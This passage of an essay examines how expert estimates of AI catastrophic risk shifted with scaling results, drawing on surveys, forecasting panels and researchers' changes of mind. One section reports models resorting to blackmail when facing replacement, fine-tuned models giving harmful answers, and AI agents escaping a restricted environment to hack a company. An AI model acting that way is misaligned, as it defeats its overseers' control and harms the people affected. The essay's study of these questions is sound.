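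One reader commented that Steinhardt's 2022 post had made them feel "more doomy about AI risk" than any other that year, though perhaps for no particularly good reason. The reader's doubt was sensible, because a high score in mathematics is evidence about AI's capabilities, while the risk also depends on how such AI would affect people.

### Two probabilities inside one estimate

An estimate of the risk by some date combines two probabilities:

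risk = P(very capable AI by that date) × P(catastrophe, given such AI)

This leaves out any catastrophe that weaker systems might cause. Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* also multiplies several probabilities, and suggests asking experts from different fields about each. Scaling results mainly affect the first factor. The table shows how much they can change the overall estimate of someone whose second factor stays at 6%.

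| Very capable AI by the date | Catastrophe, given such AI | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 6% | 4.8% |
| 95% | 6% | 5.7% |
| 100% | 6% | 6.0% |

If the scaling results persuaded someone to raise their probability of very capable AI from 80% to 95%, their estimate of the total risk should rise by less than one percentage point. Someone who went from 10% to 80% should raise theirs eightfold. The same results can therefore explain a large change in the risk estimate of a scientist who had thought such AI was centuries away, but only a small one in that of a safety researcher who had already expected it.

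The total also can't exceed the second factor. If the 25% median at the 2026 summit referred only to AI, a person who gave that answer would need a second factor of at least 25%, even if they were certain that very capable AI was coming. They would have to base that number on something other than scaling curves.

The factors are not completely separate, because if AI arrives sooner, people have less time to learn how to control it. If the first factor rises from 80% to 95%, and this raises the second from 6% to 9%, their product rises from 4.8% to about 8.6%. Scaling also showed what kind of system was likely to arrive first. Hinton said that models trained on novels and on Machiavelli would learn how to manipulate people (Fortune, 2023). But a model trained on human writing may also be better at understanding what people want from it.

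More direct evidence about the second factor came later, from observing how models behave. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code and found that it then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Later that year, the AI company Anthropic put 16 models from several developers into simulated workplaces, and many of them resorted to blackmail in some tests when they faced replacement. In 2026, a group of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a restricted computing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hinton counts this among the things people considered pure fantasy a few years ago, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reports in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026).

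These findings should raise the estimate of the second factor for anyone who had assumed that ordinary training would prevent such behavior. The workplace tests are weaker evidence than the escape, because researchers designed them to put models under pressure. None of the findings shows whether people could stop a much more capable system. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio says the danger also depends on whether rival countries and companies can agree to hold back, which is a political question. All these findings date from 2025 or later, so they cannot explain why anyone became worried in 2023.

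### People who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. He said in an interview at the time that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people (quoted in Fortune, 2023). This change concerns the first factor.

Hinton's later statements suggest that his estimate of how soon the danger will arrive has changed more than his estimate of how likely disaster is. In a BBC interview in September 2026, which 凤凰网 reported in *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), he said he had once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or less. Over roughly the same period, the probability he gave for disaster rose only from about 10% in 2023 to between 10% and 20% in October 2026. These probabilities are only loosely comparable, because he spoke of catastrophic consequences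 in 2023 and of extinction in 2026. Hinton says that nobody knows how to calculate such a figure. He uses it to convey that the danger is serious, and compares it to a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into.

Hinton's reason for thinking capable AI would be dangerous depends little on scaling. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports Hinton's view that an AI system could work out intermediate goals of its own, and that these could lead it to want to get rid of people. Safety researchers made this argument long before GPT-3.

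Yoshua Bengio gave a fuller account in August 2023, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. In 2019, he had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of superhuman AI. Bengio understood the argument but still felt good about his own work, partly because he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, its command of language had impressed him, and GPT-4 then showed clear progress in reasoning. He noticed that the design had probably not changed much, apart from more compute, longer training, and more or better data. He shortened his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

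Bengio's second factor seems to have changed through reading instead. Once he expected human-level AI soon, he began to read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. Much of what he read must have been available for years. He blames part of the delay on motivated reasoning, which means judging arguments by whether one likes their conclusions. He had built his career on the belief that his research was good for the world, and he describes "looking the other way" from catastrophic outcomes. He warns that biases probably still affect his thinking.

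If Bengio's account is right, he did not respond properly to the argument when he first saw it, and his later change of mind partly corrected that mistake. His case also shows that two people can read the same book without taking in the same evidence.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had long been a prominent critic of this kind of AI. In a podcast interview released in June 2023, he said he had once thought anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away, but some of his most basic beliefs were now collapsing. He said part of him expected AI to eclipse humanity in 5 years, part of him in 20, and part of him had no idea. *Doug Hofstadter*, Kim's transcript of the interview, includes one of his reasons. He thinks words have meaning when they consistently track things in the world, and he felt he had to start granting that chatbots use words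 this way, even though one had recently given him a nonsensical proof.

Hofstadter mainly feared that AI would surpass people. He thought it conceivable, but not clear, that AI would destroy them. His change of mind was less sudden than it sounded. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, the post that brought the interview to wider attention, notes that he had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014, years before the scaling results. In the summer of 2023 he was still criticizing GPT-4 in public. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes his warning that it is "a deep mistake" to treat such systems as reliable authorities on the world.

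Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, left a better record than any of these three because she had published numbers in advance. In 2020, she wrote a long report that estimated when AI would transform the world, based on comparisons with the computing power of the human brain. Cotra (2022), in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median date from about 2050 to about 2040. Her probability that transformative AI would arrive by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. She worked out that this was equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 3:

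(0.35 / 0.65) ÷ (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 3

Very little of this came from the scaling results. Cotra listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first was that she had lowered her threshold for transformative AI. She now thought AI could transform the world once it automated most AI research, even if it could not yet do every other kind of remote work. The continued success of scaling came fifth and raised her confidence only modestly, because her 2020 report had already given an 80% chance that scaling up existing methods would eventually work. Surprisingly fast progress on benchmarks came sixth. She thanked colleagues for discussing several of the higher-ranked reasons with her, so conversation may have influenced her more than new data did.

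Cotra also described two opposing pressures on her judgment. Admitting a large change might make her past views look unreasonable, which gave her a reason to update too slowly. But most of her friends and colleagues already expected AI soon, and she constantly heard that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early. This second pressure resembles Sunstein's limited pool of arguments. It pushed her in the opposite direction from Bengio, who had reasons to ignore the danger while he worked on making AI more capable.

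Later events suggest that Cotra's colleagues were right about the direction. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says the 2020 report's assumptions about scaling were sound, but its date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year AI systems would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By February, the best estimate for a new model was already 12 hours, with a margin of error from about 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

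### People who saw the same results and were not persuaded

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and knows the technology as well as they do. He has argued for years that scaling up language models will not produce human-level intelligence, because text teaches them too little about the physical world and they plan poorly. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest models have from text. In late 2025, he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company that would build AI around models of the physical world.

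LeCun expects machines to match human intelligence eventually, so he could accept a high value for the first factor if the date is late enough. He keeps the second factor low, and in 2024 he dismissed talk of an existential threat as "complete B.S." In his view, a desire to dominate does not follow from intelligence, and engineers can build AI systems whose goals and safety limits keep them under control.

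Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, studied under Hofstadter and described in a 2019 book how frightened he already was at a 2014 meeting at Google. She did not come to share his fear. Her main objection is that a test designed for people may not measure the same ability in a machine, which can pass by using shortcuts or having seen similar questions. She also doubts that a machine could be intelligent enough to overpower humanity yet lack the common sense to understand what people meant by their instructions. In a 2025 column for *Science*, she attributed reported cases of models lying or threatening people to role-playing learned from human text and to training that rewards answers people like.

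Mitchell and the more worried researchers therefore disagree about what the behavioral findings mean, even when they accept that the behavior happened. If a model blackmails someone because it is acting out a familiar kind of story, the finding is weaker evidence about whether future systems will have dangerous goals. Such a model could still do real damage if it had access to real computers.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also warned against reading too much into GPT-4's exam scores, pointing out that a lawyer's job is not to answer bar exam questions. In 2024, they added that scaling laws predict only how well a model predicts text, and that no law guarantees models will keep gaining new abilities, which are what users care about. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to change society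 over decades, because organizations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They think that people can keep control of AI by limiting the power they give it, and that society should prepare to withstand many kinds of harm rather than rely on one forecast.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter in September 2026. He said he loved Hinton but hated his predictions, and that the 10% to 20% figure was based on neither science nor research. Huang profits greatly from the growth of AI, so his opinion alone is weak evidence. But he is right that the figure didn't come from a measurement, and Hinton more or less agrees.

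The skeptics' doubts about AI's abilities have held up worse than their doubts about its danger. Systems built on language models have kept improving, often faster than even people with high expectations forecast. LeCun could still be right that a different design would work better, but predictions that the existing approach would soon stall have not come true. By contrast, nothing that happened between 2020 and 2023 tested whether people could control AI far more capable than themselves. A skeptic could accept every scaling result, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept most of them, and still doubt that such AI would be dangerous.

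### Why converts are weak evidence

The testimony of Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter deserves some weight, though it does not prove that the evidence was strong enough to convince anyone with an open mind. Hinton and Bengio had reasons to keep believing that their life's work was good, and Bengio found it painful to stop believing this. A hiring filter at a safety organization also cannot explain their views, since they became famous for other work.

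But their accounts are mostly retrospective, and people who have changed their minds tend to remember a clear cause and moment. Hofstadter's private remarks from 2014 show how a story of sudden conversion can leave out years of earlier doubt. Bengio's explanation of why he ignored the danger in 2019 is honest and plausible, but he wrote it after deciding that ignoring it was a mistake. If he had become less worried, he might have attributed his earlier fear to bias instead.

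Researchers who change their minds also attract attention, and those who become more worried may attract more of it. Suppose that, out of 1,000 researchers, a new model makes 30 much more worried and 30 much less worried, and the rest don't change their views. If journalists interview half of the first group and a tenth of the second, the public will hear from 15 researchers who became more worried and only 3 who became less worried, although the average opinion has not changed. Surveys that question the same researchers more than once avoid this problem because they include people journalists did not interview.

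Finally, the best-known converts influenced one another. In May 2023, Bengio said that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton, and a few months later he credited a talk by Hinton with explaining why digital minds would outstrip human ones. Hofstadter mentioned seeing an interview in which Hinton expressed regret about his life's work. By Goldman's reasoning, an outsider who has already counted Hinton should give the other two less weight than if they had reached their conclusions independently. Cotra's and Steinhardt's changes of mind are less famous, but they are better evidence of learning because both had published their expectations before the results came in. However, their records show only that they learned how quickly AI was becoming more capable.

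## Repeated surveys of experts before and after new evidence

Hinton and Bengio may be unusual, so it helps to know whether less famous researchers also changed their minds. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asked AI researchers almost the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, researchers answered the 2022 survey between June 12 and August 3, about four months before the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey took place in October, seven months after the release of GPT-4. These two surveys show what researchers thought before and after the results that attracted the most public attention.

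### Earlier dates for machines that outperform people

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the first three surveys. The main question about timing was when *high-level machine intelligence* would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone put them to use. Each person asked this question gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. They asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation.

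| Survey | Respondents | 10% chance, every task | 50% chance, every task | 50% chance, every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by thirteen years in about fourteen months. The scaling laws, GPT-3 and Chinchilla were all public by the summer of 2022, when the date was 2060. Researchers who already expected this kind of progress had no reason to change their forecasts, so the small change before then doesn't prove that they ignored the evidence. But the timing of the later jump suggests that many researchers, like Bengio, learned more from using ChatGPT and GPT-4 than from reading about scaling curves.

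Forecasts for narrower tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 had earlier forecasts in 2023 and 11 had later ones, and the average change was one year.

Researchers can also shift their forecasts to earlier dates without agreeing more with each other. In Grace and colleagues' chart, the band around the average forecast is narrower for 2023 than for 2022, but they explain that this comes from the larger sample and does not mean predictions converged.

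### Risk estimates that barely changed

The same surveys also asked about catastrophe. Two questions were about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", one from future AI advances in general and the other from people's inability to control advanced AI. Another was about how likely the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence was to be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming that such intelligence would exist.

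| Question | 2022 median | 2023 median | 2022 mean | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 5% | 5% | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from inability to control AI | 10% | 10% | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 5% | 14% | 9% |

The drop in the last row is weak evidence that researchers became less worried. The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance also fell, from 48% to 38%, but the more direct questions about extinction show no such fall. The medians may also miss small changes, since people like round numbers and few would move from 5% to 6%.

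None of these three questions set a deadline. A researcher who had always expected very capable AI to arrive eventually could therefore start to expect it decades sooner and correctly leave all three answers unchanged, because evidence about capabilities is of little help in judging whether people could control such AI. Expecting it sooner should have had more effect on estimates of the probability of extinction within the next 100 years. Grace and colleagues first asked for that estimate in 2023, when the median was 5%, so there is no earlier answer to compare it with.

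Researchers who never connected the two subjects would have produced the same pattern. Either way, the events of 2022 and 2023 moved researchers in general toward the early dates that safety specialists favor, but not toward the specialists' estimates of risk. The researchers' median risk estimate stayed at 5% or 10%. Before the 2026 summit, leaders put the risk of extinction or disempowerment from any cause before 2100 much higher, at 25%.

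Opinions on a more theoretical question were just as steady. Grace and colleagues described the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do nearly all research make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

AI Impacts has since published the 2024 results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its headline calls advanced AI "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so the move toward earlier dates seems to have continued. Researchers' views on what should be done may also have changed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In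 2023, about 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two surveys asked different questions, and a person can want slower progress for reasons other than extinction, such as job losses.

### How far to trust the comparison

AI Impacts surveyed a new sample each time, so its results do not show whether any particular person changed their mind. In 2022, it wrote to a random half of the researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. In 2023, it wrote to every researcher it could reach who had published in six conferences and journals. The average could have shifted because AI Impacts asked different people, and only a survey that follows the same people can separate that effect from people changing their minds.

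Turnover is an unlikely explanation for the change after 2022. Where Grace and colleagues checked, the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave answers very similar to those of the full sample. The field also had only fourteen months to replace its members, and the newcomers would have needed extreme views to pull the average forward by thirteen years. There was much more time for turnover in the six years from 2016 to 2022. The average date stayed nearly constant over that period, but this could be because veterans moved in one direction and newcomers held the opposite view.

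Only 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part, and a critic might suspect that worried people were more likely to answer. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that about 95% of the people who answered one question finished the survey. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines still gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, so a high turnout of AI safety enthusiasts cannot explain that median.

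Grace also found a bias in the other direction. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did expected high-level machine intelligence earlier and gave higher probabilities of extinction. Selection can also happen before a survey begins. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

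The wording of the questions had larger effects than most of the events between surveys. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents in what year high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of existing. They asked the other half how likely it was within 10, 20 or 40 years. The date with a 50% chance was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second. Asking about occupations instead of tasks made the date almost 70 years later, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

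The risk questions have a similar problem. Extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it cannot be more probable than the broader event. Yet respondents asked about the narrower event gave a median of 10%, and those asked about the broader one gave 5%. Grace and colleagues also cite a more extreme case from Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023). College graduates who had seen examples of the odds of rare events gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower than those of other graduates.

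These effects are a good reason not to take 2047 or 5% literally. They distort comparisons over time less, because AI Impacts used nearly the same wording in each survey. Even the 34-year answer from 2023 was shorter than the 37-year combined answer from 2022.

The averages also depend on how analysts fit a curve to each response and how they combine the curves, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. Grace and colleagues first reported the date from the 2022 survey as 2059, and small changes to their code and data cleaning moved it to 2060. A one-year difference between surveys is therefore not meaningful, but data cleaning is much less likely to explain a thirteen-year difference.

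### Asking the same people again

A *panel* is a survey that questions the same people more than once, which removes most of the doubt about turnover among respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, began a panel called LEAP in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP as monthly surveys of the general public and of experts, including computer scientists, economists and technologists. LEAP also includes superforecasters.

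In the summer of 2025, LEAP's members estimated how much AI would affect society by 2040. They divided their probability among the ten levels of a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question between April 20 and May 11, 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The institute reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

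| Group | Expected level, 2025 | Expected level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters shrank from 0.36 to 0.17 levels. In 2025, superforecasters most often rated "technology of the decade" as the most likely level. By 2026, they most often chose "technology of the century", which was already the experts' most common choice.

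Rational convergence predicts this kind of change. Over the same nine months of AI progress, both groups raised their estimates, and the group that had started lower raised them more. Hiring or resignations cannot explain the change, since the institute compared answers from the same people. But a panel loses members over time, and those who stay may follow AI more closely than those who drop out.

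Another possible explanation is that superforecasters read the experts' answers, which the institute had published in the first set of forecasts, and moved toward them without learning anything new about AI. In that case, their new estimate would not independently confirm the experts' view. Individual answers also moved in both directions, which the averages don't show. About 74% of the participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% (roughly 40 people) rated AI's prospects more than one level higher and 11% (roughly 29) more than one level lower. Some of them may simply have used the scale differently the second time.

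The scale also measures impact, not danger, so a technology could reach level 9 by curing most diseases or by causing a disaster. In the 2026 survey, about 58% of experts and 70% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public, who also expected the least impact. Even if experts and superforecasters now agree more closely about how important AI will be, they could still disagree as much as before about whether it will end in catastrophe.

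LEAP's superforecasters also don't expect slower progress than its experts. The institute asked when most LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists, defining AGI as affordable AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median superforecaster said 2047 and the median expert said 2050. If superforecasters worry less about AI than experts do, it is probably no longer because they expect slower progress.

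A dispute over another LEAP question shows why exact wording matters. The launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, said the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. A commenter objected that this misreported the experts' answers, and the institute later corrected its description. A forecast of what panelists will say about AI is different from a forecast of what AI will do, and this also applies to the AGI question above. The dispute does not affect the comparison of expected impact, which came from a different question.

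### Whether the evidence was shared

All of this assumes that experts have seen the same evidence. They have all heard of ChatGPT, but the arguments that advanced AI might be dangerous are less widely known. Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning to find out how well they knew these arguments. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

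One of the ideas was *instrumental convergence*, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of the experts knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. (The abstract says only 21% had heard of it, which understates their familiarity with it.) The alignment problem, the challenge of making AI systems pursue human values, was better known, with 47% knowing it well or fairly well.

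The experts least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least worried. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (methods of supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity with the idea statistically accounted for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

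Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. On this reading, the arguments are good, specialists became worried by learning them, and other experts would move in the same direction if they read more. This would be rational convergence that has not yet reached most experts.

But worry could also come first, since people who already fear AI may keep reading and pick up the vocabulary, while unconvinced readers stop early. Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern in their much larger survey. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, and those who had thought little gave 5%. On a related question, Grace and colleagues write that thinking about a subject presumably improves predictions, but that concern may be what leads people to think about it.

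Field also ran a small experiment that could help distinguish between these interpretations. Each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random: Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

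If a lack of information were the main cause of skepticism, one might expect a clearer effect. But a short passage is a poor substitute for years of reading, and only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, about 22 for each passage. With groups that small, the survey could easily have missed a modest change in opinion.

Only about 10% of the people Field contacted responded, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to do so. At most about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field carried out the project. These researchers knew the vocabulary and strongly rejected the idea that the risks are overstated, so a few people from one program could have produced much of the correlation.

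Few participants knew much about the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed with the idea that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. On a five-point scale of agreement, safety researchers averaged 3.7, and academics and people in industry averaged about 3.4. The groups differed much more on whether people could always switch off a misbehaving system, where safety researchers averaged 1.3, academics 2.9 and people in industry 2.7. Many experts therefore accepted something close to the premise of the safety argument but not the conclusion that specialists draw from it. More reading might change their minds about the off switch, but unfamiliarity with the idea of a machine resisting its owners does not fully explain their objection.

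Grace and colleagues gave some of their respondents a summary of Russell's argument that advanced AI would give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want, and then asked whether it pointed to an important problem. Of these respondents, 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field. The rest rated it less important after reading the same summary, though they may have known different things beforehand.

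Each side can also accuse the other of ignorance. In the same survey, about 55% of the researchers who answered another question thought concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Field's results support this view a little, because the most concerned participants knew slightly less about some standard machine-learning concepts. If safety specialists know the arguments about future systems better, and other researchers know current methods better, a fair test of shared evidence would have to involve teaching each group what the other knows better.

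### Agreement about the present and disagreement about the future

People who agree about what AI can do now can still expect very different things from it in the future. In August 2026, Anthropic polled its staff and a sample of American adults, and published the results in October as *The AI expectations gap*. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. But 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

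LEAP produced a similar pattern with numbers that are easier to compare. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the longest software tasks that AI models can complete with 80% success, as measured by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR defines a task's length as the time it takes human experts. When the survey began in April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The forecasts of when the record would reach 8 hours were spread over nine years, with experts answering 2030, superforecasters 2028 and the public 2037.

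As in QuantEcon's coin simulation, forecasts of the next result were close while beliefs about the longer run stayed far apart. But new results arrive quickly. Before the survey closed, METR reported a score of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model, so most of the improvement that experts expected by December had happened by May.

A clear enough result can settle a disagreement of this kind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports LEAP's 2025 forecasts of whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave it at least an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. In 2023, Grace and colleagues' respondents expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a long-standing problem of this sort. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that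 OpenAI published an AI-generated, computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Experts who disagreed can now examine the same proof, but no comparable result exists for the probability of a catastrophe.

Anthropic's employees and the public may also share less evidence than their agreement about AI's present abilities suggests. Staff at an AI company can see unreleased models and how fast they improve, which would give them a good reason to expect more from AI by 2030. But selection and enclave polarization could also have contributed to the 91%, and a single staff poll cannot show how much.

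## Debates in which opposing groups shared their arguments

Two projects by the Forecasting Research Institute tested rational convergence more directly than surveys do, since surveys can show that researchers' estimates changed but not whether the researchers had all considered the same arguments. In both projects, people who disagreed about AI risk exchanged arguments for weeks or months and could revise their estimates as they went, but their estimates barely converged.

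### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. They worked in four stages, revising their forecasts while debating them in teams. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward accuracy, so the Forecasting Research Institute also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes bonus payments for people who did this accurately and also wrote persuasive explanations.

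At the end, the median probabilities for AI causing a disaster by 2100 were:

| Group | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The gap between them was about as wide at the end as at the start, and few people changed their minds even among the most active participants. In the study, a catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and the extinction question also covered a fall in the population to below 5,000.

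The format may be partly to blame. Participants who commented on the announcement described slow written exchanges with about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. One usually waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came. Another suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn.

Selection also affected who took part. According to the same discussion, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and one commenter suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long promoted work on AI risk, while only 9% of the superforecasters had. This could help explain why the experts started with higher estimates, but not why the two groups failed to converge after four months of argument.

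### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the probabilities that each group had given to four AI outcomes that occurred. Three were scores on benchmarks, including QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension. The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

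| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts gave these outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The same general improvement in language models lay behind all four outcomes, so they don't count as four independent successes for the experts.

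The superforecasters did better than the experts on climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while the experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster technological change in both AI and carbon capture, but their forecasts were more accurate only for AI.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters typically failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

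The institute also compared forecasters' short-range accuracy with their estimates of the various long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. The tournament therefore gives little help to an outsider who hopes to settle the dispute by trusting the side with the better record. The experts' better forecasts of AI progress are a reason to trust them about when very capable AI will arrive, but little reason to trust them about how dangerous it will be.

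### Eight weeks with selected opponents

When the institute published the tournament's results in July 2023, some readers doubted that it had been a fair test. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggested that many participants had never heard the arguments about human extinction from AI and had too little time to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, a participant, had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that smart people thought recent AI progress was hype, and he was unprepared to argue with them.

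By then the institute had run a smaller project, in April and May 2023, partly to find out whether closer engagement would bring the two sides together. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents agree to describe each other's views fairly and to look together for evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full account. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in December 2025.

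Eleven participants, nine superforecasters and two experts, were skeptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were concerned researchers, whom the organizers expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization that funded the project, recommended many of them. The skeptics read a series of essays arguing that AI could make this century decisive, and most of them questioned AI risk specialists in three seminars. Everyone debated on a private forum and had a one-to-one video call with an opponent every two weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

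Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as human extinction, or a collapse in which the population stays below 1 million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which AI took control but left most people alive and prosperous would not count.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
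|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

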